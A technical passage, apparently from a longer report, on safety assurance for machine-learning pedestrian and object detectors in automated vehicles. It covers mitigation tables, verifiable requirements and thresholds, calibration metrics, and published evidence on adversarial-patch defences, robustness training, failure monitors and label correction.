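- Researchers and standards bodies should develop better methods and shared vocabularies for describing a vehicle's behaviour and the competencies it needs.
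- Researchers should find ways to break safety measures for the whole vehicle down into measures for components, including AI performance metrics.

A development team can do only the first two now. The last matters for the pedestrian detector because a target such as "fewer injuries than human drivers cause" does not determine how many missed boxes are acceptable.

### One set of statistical methods for BMW's cars

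Experience at BMW supports using the same analysis for machine learning and other components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the approach behind the company's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper reports that its statistical methods largely apply whatever the underlying technology, and it distinguishes between machine learning and other components only where necessary.

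One of their simplified examples shows why. A car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. The framework estimates each probability of a miss as

p = (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2),

so that a sensor with no observed misses does not get a probability of zero. The estimates are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together is

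p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 90,000. Engineers who tested the complete system as a black box would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. The calculation uses only counts of misses, so it works for a DNN, a hand-written program or a mixture.

The paper names overfitting as an issue that needs extra care with machine learning. This concern is only partly specific to machine learning, however, because the paper describes separate validation data as a common requirement in safety validation. It recommends restricting developers' access to the data in any case.

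Learning also affects whether the multiplication is valid, because the sensors must fail independently. The framework supports this assumption with different types of sensor and independent training datasets. If the same annotators skipped people behind parked cars in both the camera and the lidar data, both networks might miss the same people, and the real risk could be far higher than one in 90,000.

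The framework also requires engineers to know which conditions affect a sensor. In another illustrative example, the chosen factors explain about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of a sensor's detection distance, and the rest is simulated as random noise. With a DNN, some of that noise could be a systematic reaction to a texture or colour that nobody measured. The methods' assumptions are harder to check for an opaque network, even though the methods may be independent of the technology.

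### Does machine learning break the V-model?

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, describe a deeper conflict between learned components and the V-model used in conventional safety engineering. In the V-model, engineers work down one side from requirements to detailed design and code, then up the other side through tests, each of which checks the specification at the same level. They point out that a learned component has no written requirements at the lower levels. Its training data take their place, and nobody knows whether the data are complete. People also can't rely on their own sense of which scenes are "almost the same" to predict how the network will respond.

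Koopman put the point more strongly in a 2024 talk to the US Department of Transportation, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment*. The talk's summary refers to "fundamental incompatibilities" between conventional safety engineering and machine learning. Nolte and colleagues quote the line "Machine Learning breaks the Vee" from one of the slides and explain the argument in Bayesian terms. A rigorous process gives engineers good reason to believe that a system is safe before they test it, and the tests confirm or refute that belief. Without such a process, the tests have to provide nearly all the evidence.

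Koopman and Wagner calculated how much testing that could take. New York's taxis had one critical crash per 134 million miles in 2015. If crashes are random and independent, the distance a fleet must drive without one to show with confidence C that it is at least as safe is

134 million × ln(1 / (1 − C)).

The required driving distance is about 401 million miles for 95% confidence. A car with hand-written software would need the same distance if engineers had no other evidence. On this view, the harm specific to machine learning is that it weakens the other evidence.

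Nolte and colleagues reply that machine learning is only one reason the established process breaks down. Much of the difficulty comes from the open world, so developers of any automated vehicle need to analyse its surroundings, record their assumptions and update them. Koopman and Wagner's own slides partly support this. Besides requirements hidden in training data, they list two difficulties with fitting full autonomy into the V-model: nobody may be able to take control of the car, and programs that use random choices can make tests impossible to repeat. Both difficulties would remain after the substitution test.

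But the reply does not remove the original objection. If a team instead keeps the DNN but uses it in a closed environment, such as a factory hall with a fixed set of objects, it avoids most of the unexpected situations that occur on the street. The network still has no readable design that engineers could check against a specification. The open world and the learned component therefore weaken the V-model separately, and a city car has both problems.

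The National Academies take a middle position. They treat machine learning and open-world applications as two sources of difficulty, and conclude that engineers need to change the V-model but can keep its phases. In the requirements phase, engineers would specify the amount and variety of training data for each driving scenario, and use trial training to estimate how much data they need to reach a given accuracy. A separate team would write its own data requirements for testing. Some assumptions would still go unchecked until the car is in use, such as that the unfamiliar objects in the test resemble those the car will meet.

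Koopman does not seem to want to abandon safety engineering either. *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) quotes him criticising the belief that "testing gets you safety" and saying that many AI developers do not understand safety assurance. The remaining disagreement is about how much the old process needs to change. Koopman co-wrote *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), a seminar report that calls AI disruptive for existing safety methods. Nolte and colleagues cite the same report in support of more engineering rigour.

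### What depends on the answer

The choice of standard depends mainly on the component. A hand-written detector falls outside ISO/PAS 8800 because people define all its rules, but ISO 21448 still applies. The EU AI Act might also cover it, since Nolte and colleagues consider the Act's definition of AI broad enough to include complex rule-based systems. If the car uses a DNN, both ISO documents apply, and the substitution test shows where to start. Work on the limits of the ODD can begin under ISO 21448, but incomprehensibility needs methods for AI from the beginning.

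The answer also affects who is responsible for each concern. Systems engineers can take the concerns that remain, and machine-learning engineers can take those that disappear. Each of the nine that change needs two named owners or, better, two entries. For labelling quality, the data team would own the training labels and the test team would own the test labels.

Treating a shared concern as two unrelated problems can waste work. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* reports that overlapping standards lead to duplicated effort and sometimes gaps in responsibility. For example, electric scooters could appear as an unknown scenario in the ISO 21448 analysis and as distributional shift in the AI analysis. Two teams might then monitor for them separately, although one team could watch for new kinds of traffic and report to both the engineers who decide how the car should behave and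 those who collect training images.

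## Pairing each concern with mitigations and a pass criterion

The owner of a concern has to decide what to do about it and when to stop. A table of mitigations helps only with the first decision. If the row for labelling quality lists only "labelling guidelines", the data team can write the guidelines and close the row even if the labels are bad. The row also needs a verifiable requirement, which is a pass-or-fail criterion for deciding when the evidence is sufficient.

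### The Bosch table of 2020

Willers and colleagues proposed ten mitigation approaches for their nine concerns.

| Mitigation approach | What the team does |
|---|---|
| MA-1: Data acquisition strategy | Specifies the weather, roads and objects the data must contain, then searches the raw data for gaps this description missed |
| MA-2: Reliable confidence information | Calibrates the network's confidence or estimates its uncertainty |
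| MA-3: Grey-box methods | Uses heat maps or more interpretable outputs to study why the network made a prediction |
| MA-4: Adversarial threat models and defences | Decides what an attacker could do, then trains the network to resist it or adds an attack detector |
| MA-5: Testing | Tests known difficult cases and looks for unknown ones in randomly collected field data |
| MA-6: Deep analysis of test results | Looks for patterns in the errors and in correct but uncertain predictions |
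| MA-7: Data partitioning guidelines | Keeps consecutive video frames in the same set and records test data on other days and in other places |
| MA-8: Labelling guidelines | Sets rules for labels and for extra annotations such as weather, and checks that annotators follow them |
| MA-9: Safety-related evaluation | Concentrates on objects that matter for safety and treats a miss over several frames as worse than a miss in one |
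| MA-10: Continuous learning and updating | Collects new data on the road, retrains the network offline and replaces the version in the car |

They then linked the approaches to the concerns.

| Concern | Linked mitigations |
|---|---|
| SC-1: Data distribution is not a good approximation of real world | Data acquisition (MA-1), confidence (MA-2), testing (MA-5), analysis of results (MA-6), labelling (MA-8) |
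| SC-2: Distributional shift over time | Confidence (MA-2), updating (MA-10) |
| SC-3: Incomprehensible behaviour | Grey-box methods (MA-3) |
| SC-4: Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Data acquisition (MA-1), confidence (MA-2), testing (MA-5), analysis of results (MA-6), updating (MA-10) |
| SC-5: Unreliable confidence information | Confidence (MA-2), grey-box methods (MA-3), testing (MA-5) |
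| SC-6: Brittleness | Confidence (MA-2), adversarial defences (MA-4), testing (MA-5), analysis of results (MA-6), updating (MA-10) |
| SC-7: Inadequate separation of test and training data | Partitioning (MA-7) |
| SC-8: Dependence on labelling quality | Labelling (MA-8) |
| SC-9: Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Safety-related evaluation (MA-9) |

Four of the nine concerns have only one mitigation each, and if it fails, nothing else in the table supports the argument. How much this matters depends on the mitigation. A program can check whether neighbouring frames are in different sets, so one measure may be enough for SC-7. Incomprehensible behaviour is harder to address. Willers and colleagues accept that grey-box methods do not allow an analytical safety evaluation, and that engineers must first show that the methods are trustworthy.

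A row with many mitigations can also be weak. Brittleness has five mitigations, but testing and analysing results only reveal where the network is brittle, and confidence information only helps the rest of the car react to a doubtful output. The other two, adversarial defences and retraining, can change the network itself, but the defences target attacks rather than conditions such as fog.

The table also pairs three mitigations with concerns that the text on those mitigations does not mention: testing with unreliable confidence, analysis of results with unsuitable data distribution, and updating with brittleness. All three pairings are plausible; testing, for example, is how anyone would measure calibration. But a team that copies the table into an assurance case has to supply the missing reasoning.

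### Five arguments that rely on confidence

Reliable confidence information helps mitigate five concerns (SC-1, SC-2, SC-4, SC-5 and SC-6), more than any other measure does. If the pedestrian detector assigns high confidence to wrong predictions about people in reflective clothing, the arguments for all five become weaker. An assessor should therefore not count the measure's five rows as independent pieces of support.

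The dependence extends beyond the five links. The analysis of test results looks at correct predictions with high uncertainty, because the network may have been right by luck. The safety-related evaluation can tolerate an error on a relevant object if the car receives a low confidence value as a warning. Both need trustworthy confidence, so SC-9 may be affected too. A detector that attaches its confidence to boxes may also provide no warning value if it draws no box around a pedestrian.

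The first mitigation for SC-5, unreliable confidence information, is "enabling the output of reliable confidence information", which restates the goal but gives no method. The text does name methods, such as recalibrating the network's probabilities or switching off random parts of the network and comparing the results.

Willers and colleagues also describe two ways to measure success. Testers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and calculate the calibration error of each bin b:

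error(b) = |share correct in b − average confidence in b|.

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over all bins, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap. Both depend heavily on the number of bins. Suppose half of a detector's boxes have a confidence of 0.65, the other half have 0.95, and 80% of each half are correct. With one bin, the average confidence is 0.80 and the error is zero. With a separate bin for each half, the error is 0.15 in both bins. The same network could pass or fail a limit of 0.05 depending on the bins, so the pass criterion has to fix them in advance.

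Willers and colleagues left open when a concern is sufficiently mitigated, and hoped that standards committees would collect experience and agree on suitable thresholds. Many of the methods have settings with no single correct value, and engineers often cannot calculate the limit for a safe network.

### Why the 2024 revision leaves out mitigations

Abrecht and colleagues refined the concerns but did not add a new mitigation table, because mitigations depend on the system and have a many-to-many relation with concerns. For example, combining several sensors can help counter adversarial attacks on one network, reduce flickering detections between frames, and estimate uncertainty. Adversarial training can also help counter the attacks.

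The dependence on the system is the stronger reason, because the 2020 table already accommodated the many-to-many relation. The car in the running example has a single camera, so its developers could not use a recommendation to combine sensors.

The revised descriptions still suggest some measures. For leakage, Abrecht and colleagues mention a test set that developers never receive and Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes in which each city appears in only one of the sets. A team could adopt the criterion that no city appears in both the training and the test data. If the car will drive in only one city, the team would have to separate the data by district instead.

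### Sorting by technique, property or evidence

Annex G of ISO/PAS 8800 mostly groups measures by technique. In ISO's final draft, the annex is about 16 pages long and begins with redundant architectures. The longest list of headings is on training and includes robust learning, transfer learning, confidence calibration, saliency maps and data augmentation. Other parts cover monitoring, changes to the model and the computer that will run it. Only a few headings name a problem, such as distributional shift.

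This arrangement suits an engineer choosing a training method. It is less convenient for someone who starts from a concern, because the annex has no heading for leakage or wrong labels, and the clause on data is more likely to cover them. The annex is also informative, which in a standards document means it offers guidance rather than requirements.

The clause on control and mitigation measures in TR 5469 is also arranged by technique. Its headings include switching to another system when a detection mechanism finds a problem, keeping behaviour within safe limits with a supervision function, and using diverse redundant components. The ten Bosch approaches concentrate on the network and its data, so a team that used only the Bosch table could overlook ordinary code that limits what the car does after a wrong output.

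ISO/IEC has developers relate each desirable property to topics and then to detailed methods, from which they derive acceptance criteria. An overall argument has to show that these criteria agree with general limits on risk that do not depend on the technology. Without this argument, a team might choose a criterion because its favourite method does well on it.

ISO/IEC also gives four criteria for data, which are easier to apply than the general scheme. For people in reflective clothing at night, they would lead to these questions:

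- Do the datasets contain this situation at all?
- Do the test data cover its reasonable variations, such as strips on jackets, trousers and rucksacks?
- Are there enough varied examples of each?
- Does the result stay the same when the image changes in ways that a person would consider unimportant?

*An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, 2021) presents KI Absicherung's overall method, which starts from risk and builds the assurance case on evidence. Hüger's slides reproduce the scheme, which sorts measures into four groups (data, the DNN, the architecture and testing) and pairs each group with metrics. A measure counts as evidence only when a metric shows its effect.

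For brittleness, the requirement is that the detector keeps performing under reasonable disturbances, which engineers derive from the ODD, the data and the sensor specifications. The metric is performance on altered images. One of the measures is a Wiener filter, which removes traces of an attack from an image's frequencies before the network processes it. The evidence is the measure's effect on the metric. The Bosch table lacks the requirement and the metric, but the slides do not include a threshold for sufficient performance.

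### From a concern to a verifiable requirement

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer et al., 2024) gives the fullest scheme. A team first selects the concerns that apply to its system, then divides each one into sub-goals until a metric can provide meaningful evidence. General robustness, for example, is too broad to measure, so the team would narrow it to sub-goals such as robustness to fog. For each sub-goal, the team writes one or more verifiable requirements. It then applies metrics and mitigation measures repeatedly until the system meets every requirement.

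The result is a table in which each row lists a concern, a life-cycle stage, a sub-goal, a verifiable requirement and a measure. Engineers can filter it by stage to see what they have to do at each one. Gaps show which concerns still have no measure.

Some requirements are not numerical. For poor design choices, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that at least n independent experts must have reviewed and approved the reasons, with n depending on how critical the application is. Where a number is possible, they sometimes set one for each condition. Their requirement for robustness is

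PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i,

where PI is a performance score, Dᵢ is a dataset for one condition, such as fog or dust on the lens, and vᵢ is its minimum. A good score in sunshine therefore cannot compensate for a poor one in fog.

A team can also close a sub-goal by arguing that it needs no measure. In the train case study, the risk analysis rated the likelihood of an adversarial attack as negligible, so the team needs only an argument approved by safety, AI and railway experts. ISO/IEC allows something similar when the only possible victims of an attack are the possible attackers. That exception would not cover the city detector, because the victim of an attack, such as a pedestrian hit by the car after someone sticks a pattern on a van, is usually not the attacker.

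### Wrong labels in a track detector

The case study comes from safe.trAIn, the driverless train project. A network receives a camera image and marks each pixel as 1 if it shows the track and 0 otherwise. The labels have the same form, and annotators can easily disagree about them. One may mark only the metal rails, while another includes the whole track bed. If the rails take up 900 pixels and the whole track bed takes up 6,000, the intersection over union of the two labels is 900 / 6,000 = 0.15, even though both annotators worked carefully.

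Schnitzer and colleagues divide the concern about inaccurate labels into three sub-goals with five verifiable requirements, all in the data stage. They give no numbers, so the thresholds in the table are illustrative.

| Sub-goal | Verifiable requirement | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| G1.1: A labelling process ensures accurate labels | VR1.1.1: The process follows quality guidelines | None |
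| G1.1 | VR1.1.2: Annotators have taken a test on the guidelines | Pass mark of 90% |
| G1.2: The team has checked label accuracy and its effect on the model | VR1.2.1: A person has reviewed more than x% of the labels | x = 10 |
| G1.2 | VR1.2.2: Wrong labels change the model's score by no more than ε | ε = 0.02 |
| G1.3: The team finds wrong labels automatically and resolves them | VR1.3: The team has corrected or removed every image whose label score is below v | v = 0.8 |

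#### Measuring the effect of wrong labels

To check VR1.2.2, the team trains the same kind of network twice. One version, F_acc, learns from accurate labels, and the other, F_inacc, learns from labels that the team has deliberately spoiled. The team then tests both on separate images with accurate labels. The requirement is

|PI(F_acc, D_test) − PI(F_inacc, D_test)| ≤ ε,

where PI is the mean intersection over union. If the two versions score 0.91 and 0.88, the difference is 0.03 and the requirement fails. The team would then need stricter labelling or a training method that is less sensitive to errors.

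A network can pass despite serious failures. If the team averages the score over images and the network misses the track completely in 2% of them, scoring 0 instead of 0.9, its average drops by only 0.018. It still passes, although the train might be unable to locate its track in those images. A minimum score for each important type of scene would also be useful.

The result also depends on how the team adds errors to the labels. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that networks can cope with many random errors but are more likely to learn a wrong pattern from systematic ones. Randomly moving label edges would therefore be a poor way to test the effect of an annotator who always leaves out the track bed. The finding applies to the real detector only if the team trains it the same way as the two test versions.

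#### Requirements that measure effort

The review requirement, VR1.2.1, has a different weakness. A report showing that people have checked x% of the labels is enough to meet it, whatever they found. A stricter version would limit the error rate. If reviewers check n randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, they can conclude with confidence C that the error rate is below p when

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

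Showing with 95% confidence that the label error rate is below 1% requires a sample of n = 299. This is far less work than checking 10% of a large dataset, and it provides more information about the labels.

The automatic check in VR1.3 uses confident learning, a method that identifies labels that are probably wrong by comparing them with the predictions of a separate model. It gives each image x with label y a score CLM(x, y), and the team has to correct or remove the image if the score is below v. A very low v would flag nothing, so the team would pass without correcting or removing any images. A high v could flag unusual scenes that the separate model predicts poorly, and the team would lose some of its rare cases if it removed these images instead of checking them.

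### Where the thresholds come from

Schnitzer and colleagues leave teams of safety, AI and domain experts to set the thresholds, because they see no value that would suit every use. They do not claim that the metrics in their example are enough to show that a concern is absent. They also warn that a concern can lose part of its meaning when a team divides it into sub-goals, and that meeting all the requirements gives no estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm.

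In their final report on safe.trAIn, Meller and colleagues write that the partners identified 22 concerns and implemented 20 metrics, each with a fact sheet on its uses and limits. Siemens Mobility has continued to use the labelling process since the project ended. This suggests the scheme is practical, but not that the chosen requirements are strict enough.

The project did derive one threshold from risk. Regional trains meet a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so the safety experts set a limit on the probability that the system fails when it is needed:

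1 − recall ≤ 1%,

where recall is the share of real obstacles that the system detects. At one obstacle a year, this allows about one miss per train in a hundred years. A city car that had to brake for a pedestrian once a month would miss one roughly every eight years at the same rate, so the figure cannot simply be carried over.

The target applies to the whole system, while ε and v in the label example apply to the data and training of a single network. Meller and colleagues do not show how to derive one from the other. Until somebody does, a value such as ε = 0.02 is an expert judgement, and the assurance case should present it as one.

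### Rows for the pedestrian detector

The same scheme works for the missing images of people in reflective clothing at night. The thresholds are again illustrative.

| Sub-goal | Verifiable requirement | Measure if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contain such people | At least 5,000 images, with five types of garment and three levels of street lighting | Plan more recording sessions |
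| Their labels are correct | No mistakes in 299 randomly chosen labels | Revise the guidelines and relabel |
| The detector finds them | No misses among 299 independently recorded pedestrians, at distances where the car can still stop | Add data or change the network, then retrain |
| The detector does not brake for reflective objects | No more than one false detection per thousand images of signs, cones and bollards | Add such objects to the training data |

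Each row has a criterion that the team could fail to meet. The third criterion measures the detector itself, so the team can't close the concern just by collecting images. The fourth is there because more training on bright strips could increase ghost braking. If the detector fails the third criterion and the team retrains it after studying the misses, the next test needs 299 new pedestrians to avoid leakage.

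Retraining can also undo passes in other rows. For example, adding images of reflective jackets might make the detector worse at finding children in dark coats. According to ISO/IEC, engineers cannot test measures in the training data separately, although they usually can do so with measures in conventional software. The team should therefore record each pass for a specific version of the network and repeat all behavioural tests after every retraining.

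## Judging whether the listed mitigations work

A mitigation table pairs measures with concerns, but even a plausible pairing may be untested. Schwalbe accepts a method as a source of evidence only if it measures what the claim requires, engineers already know that it works, and they apply it correctly. Claims about performance also need suitable metrics, representative test data and statistical significance.

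Many experiments on perception meet only some of these conditions because they score images separately, while a car reacts to a sequence of them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's software stops tracking the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more in a row lead to a crash. An average score would be the same if the fourteen misses were scattered over a minute.

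### Adversarial patches

Adversarial training works well against the attacks it covers, but the benefit may not extend to other objects. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) added patches to images from COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, mislabeled it or placed the box badly. They measured accuracy on ordinary images with mAP50, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right.

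| Detector | Successful attacks on stop signs | Successful attacks on people | Accuracy on ordinary images | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.8% | 68.5% | 0.562 | 1 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 19.0% | 67.6% | 0.539 | 1 |
| AdROD, always on | 19.5% | 17.2% | 0.541 | 13.1 |

Training on patched stop signs hardly protected the detection of people. A team that cited the stop-sign result for its pedestrian detector would have almost no evidence that the mitigation works there, and the detector would still lose about 4% of its accuracy on ordinary images.

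Wu and colleagues' defence, AdROD, trains only on ordinary images. It randomly generates ten slightly different detectors for each frame, so an attacker cannot prepare a patch for exactly those ten. This protects both kinds of object, but it cuts the speed on a small vehicle computer from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. A second version runs the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears, and averages 13.9 frames per second during an attack. Its weakness is that a pedestrian whom the basic detector never found will not trigger the extra detectors, because that person was never tracked.

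Wu and colleagues also tested a printed patch on a real stop sign. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in every frame between 8 and 4 metres from the sign. With the defence, it succeeded in an average of 2.5% of frames over the whole approach for the always-on version and 5.8% for the on-demand version. The benefit was smaller in recordings from an outside security challenge, where a car drove at 20 km/h and the always-on version reduced successful attacks from 76% to 31% for one patch. Whether a car would still stop depends on how the remaining failures are spread over time. Wu and colleagues therefore also simulated the whole driving system, and report that the on-demand version was fast enough for the car to stop safely at a patched sign.

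Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured errors in the estimated distance to the car in front, which relates more closely to braking. They tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system already on the market. For cars less than 20 metres away, the strongest attack made the system overestimate the distance by an average of 34.45 metres. Training on a mixture of attacks reduced this error to 5.84 metres.

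The same training had a serious side effect. When the images contained random noise, the retrained network placed cars 60 to 80 metres away about 43 metres too close, whereas the original network was off by only 0.14 metres. This error might make a car brake unnecessarily. It occurred with only one of the four types of disturbance, so it may come from a problem in that training run. Averaging over all distances and disturbances could have hidden the error.

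Training against one attack can also make another more effective. A stop-sign detector that Chen and colleagues trained against printed stickers scored 41% on images with a different attack, compared with 73% for the detector without that training. They also used a generative model to repair attacked images before passing them to the network. This reduced the close-range distance error to 4.98 metres but took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres.

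All these results hold only for the attacks the researchers tried. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tests 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 94,000 images, and concludes that attackers can substantially bypass existing defences by adapting to them. It also finds that how accurately a defence locates patches is a poor measure of how well it works, and that the average precision for the attacked object is a better one.

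A certified defence replaces trial attacks with a proof. One such method, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the image with square masks, one or two at a time. If the network gives the right answer for every combination, no patch of up to a given size can change the result. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 2,000 images of German traffic signs, with 666 combinations per image. With an ordinary network, the proof succeeded for 4.8% of the images, mainly because a mask over the centre can hide the number on a speed limit sign. Training the network on masked signs raised this to 60.0%.

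Saxena and colleagues report that the new training lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 96.1% to 93.7%, with PatchCleanser in use in both cases. The ordinary network without any defence scored 99.2%, so adopting the whole package raises the error rate on unattacked signs almost eightfold, from 0.8% to 6.3%. This could easily do more harm than good if attacks are rare. The patches were also digital, and recognising a sign that fills the image is easier than finding a pedestrian in a street.

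Defending a detector does not have to reduce its performance this much. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, a certified defence that reduces object detectors' performance on ordinary images, including those in the driving dataset KITTI, by less than 1%. Its guarantee applies only to the objects it can certify, so a team would need to know what share of pedestrians it certifies.

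### Rain, noise and other disturbances

Training on corrupted data usually improves accuracy on the same kinds of corruption. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests this on two lidar datasets, KITTI and ONCE. The training data contain one artificially corrupted copy of every clean frame, with six types of corruption applied across the dataset at the second-highest of five levels. Accuracy on corrupted data improved in all six combinations of detector and object class on KITTI, and in five of six on ONCE.

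The test used the same six types of corruption as the training, so the result is evidence about those six but not about brittleness in general. The method also changes the order of the training data and the size of the network, and the overall comparison does not separate these effects. A stronger test of the pedestrian detector would leave one disturbance, such as glare, out of training and then measure whether the detector still finds pedestrians when it is present.

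Some measures that should make a network more robust make it less robust. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence, lowered one network's accuracy on shadowed signs by up to 18.7 percentage points. Adding random noise during training lowered it by up to 23.3 points. The paper's own method, which uses a large vision-language model to guide the training of a smaller network, improved accuracy under every attack tested and kept or improved accuracy on ordinary images in seven of eight settings. The trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy is therefore common but avoidable.

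Robustness training can also affect a detector's confidence scores, which other mitigations rely on. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares training methods for snow and rain on accuracy, calibration and computation required. A team that retrains its detector for rain should repeat its calibration tests, even if the mitigation table lists those tests in another row.

### Warnings about missed objects

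Reliable confidence information is listed as a mitigation for more concerns than any other measure in the 2020 Bosch table, but it gives no warning when the detector draws no box around a pedestrian.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) shows that rejecting uncertain detections can limit wrong detections but not missed cars. Several lidar networks look for cars, and the system accepts a detection only if its uncertainty is below a threshold. The main measure is the share of accepted detections that are wrong, which does not count cars that no network found. A stricter threshold also rejects some correct detections, so the system can miss cars that the networks found. The paper also describes an extreme case in which the system accepts detections in so few frames that it meets the limit on wrong detections even though every accepted detection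 is wrong. A criterion for this mitigation therefore needs a second limit, on missed objects.

A monitor can instead try to predict whether the detector has missed a person. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested this on COCO photographs in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They trained their monitor on images with and without missed people, and it compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. They set it to raise a false alarm on 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The table gives the share of people that the detector found in the images each monitor accepted.

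| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Photographs with rain, snow or fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Three methods that flag unfamiliar input | 65.1–65.5% | 67.3–68.3% |
| Monitor trained to predict missed people | 84.5% | 71.4% |

The three methods for detecting unfamiliar input barely helped with ordinary photographs, probably because a small or half-hidden person is hard to detect but not unusual. On sketches, which differ greatly from the training photographs, two of them did better than the trained monitor. Monitors for unfamiliar input are therefore reasonable mitigations for domain mismatch, but this experiment gives little reason to expect them to reveal most missed pedestrians.

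The trained monitor is more promising, with three reservations. Its benefit was much smaller in bad weather, where the share of missed people in accepted images fell by 16% instead of 57%. It also does not locate the people the detector missed, so the car still has to decide how to respond to a warning. At ten images per second, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about one false alarm every two seconds on a road where the detector was finding everyone, too often for the car to make an emergency stop each time. Finally, Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay that running a second large network would add.

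Newer monitors address parts of this problem. *TRIM* (2026) uses sequences of lidar frames from the nuScenes driving dataset, and predicts current or imminent misses better than an otherwise similar monitor that uses one frame at a time. Earlier monitors predicted a frame's average precision, which can stay high when the detector misses one object. *LFA* (2026) instead trains a camera monitor to predict whether the detector misses any object in the frame, which is much closer to what the pedestrian detector needs.

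### Corrected labels and fleet data

Label correction addresses a real problem in driving data. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of the original pedestrian annotations in KITTI were missing or inaccurate when compared with new, high-quality labels. Automatic methods missed up to 66% of the errors, and poor annotators could introduce more errors than they fixed.

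This tests the pairing directly, because the concern is label quality, which the experiment measures. It does not show how many more pedestrians a detector would find after training on the corrected data. Because some annotations are missing, reviewers need to sample whole images and look for everyone in them. Checking a random sample of existing labels can reveal badly placed boxes but not people who were never labeled.

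The evidence for retraining on fleet data is weaker. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how a monitor that detects a change in the incoming data can trigger retraining of both the network and the monitor, as well as an update to the safety case. This procedure is sensible for distributional shift, but describing it doesn't show how well it works. A useful experiment would compare the old and retrained networks on fresh recordings of both the changed and the original conditions. For instance, the retrained network should detect more electric-scooter riders without missing more children.

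Fleet retraining also depends on which images the cars send back. If they upload only images with unfamiliar content or low detector confidence, they may never upload images of pedestrians the detector missed with high confidence. The manufacturer could then collect millions of images and still have few examples of the detector's worst errors. Uploading some images at random would help.

### Explanations and safety-weighted metrics

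Explanation methods help engineers form hypotheses about a fault. *VISLIX* (2025) presents a tool that groups similar errors of a detector and uses a language model to describe what the images in each group have in common. Its demonstration includes a car detector. The descriptions can be inconsistent or wrong, partly because the language model adds details that are not in the images.

An engineer should therefore test each explanation on new data. If the tool links misses to reflective strips, the team can photograph the same people at the same distance with and without strips. A clearly higher miss rate with strips would support the explanation. Without such a test, the team could trust a convincing but wrong explanation and collect thousands of images that do not help.

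Safety-weighted metrics can change which network a team chooses. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises missed objects that the car could collide with. In its results, one entry has a lower mean average precision than another (0.22 against 0.37) but a higher safety score (0.58 against 0.47). According to the paper, a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle, because prediction and planning also matter.

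*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) uses a metric that separates safe errors from unsafe ones. An error counts as unsafe if the detector places an object too far away by more than a set margin, since the car may brake too late. This seems reasonable, although placing an object much too close can cause ghost braking.

The most relevant test of a safety metric is whether it predicts collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks its metric against the collision rate in closed-loop simulation, where the car acts on the detector's output and its actions affect what it sees next. This is better evidence that safety metrics address the concern about safety-agnostic evaluation than a new ranking of detectors on recorded images would be. The result still depends on the simulated car's planner, because a more cautious one might avoid collisions despite the same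 detection errors.

### Sensor fusion and shared causes of failure

Sensor fusion can reduce the damage when one sensor gives poor data. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) tests detectors that combine visible-light and infrared images. On drone images of vehicles, a baseline detector trained with blur and noise kept 92.0% of its accuracy under artificial degradation. A version that accounts for the quality of each input kept 97.1% and was 1.5 percentage points more accurate on ordinary images. The experiment supports fusion in principle, but it compares two fusion methods on aerial images. A carmaker would need separate evidence for detecting pedestrians with a camera, lidar and radar.

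Redundancy also helps less when the same condition affects every channel. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) compares four recent camera detectors on increasingly corrupted images, and all four lose accuracy in a similar way. Adding a second camera network would therefore do little to protect against heavy blur, even if it had a different design.

Rain is a more complicated shared cause. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains that rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery. Late detections therefore tend to occur when the car needs more room to stop, so treating the two as independent could underestimate the risk. The framework recommends keeping even a weak influence in the model if it affects several redundant channels.

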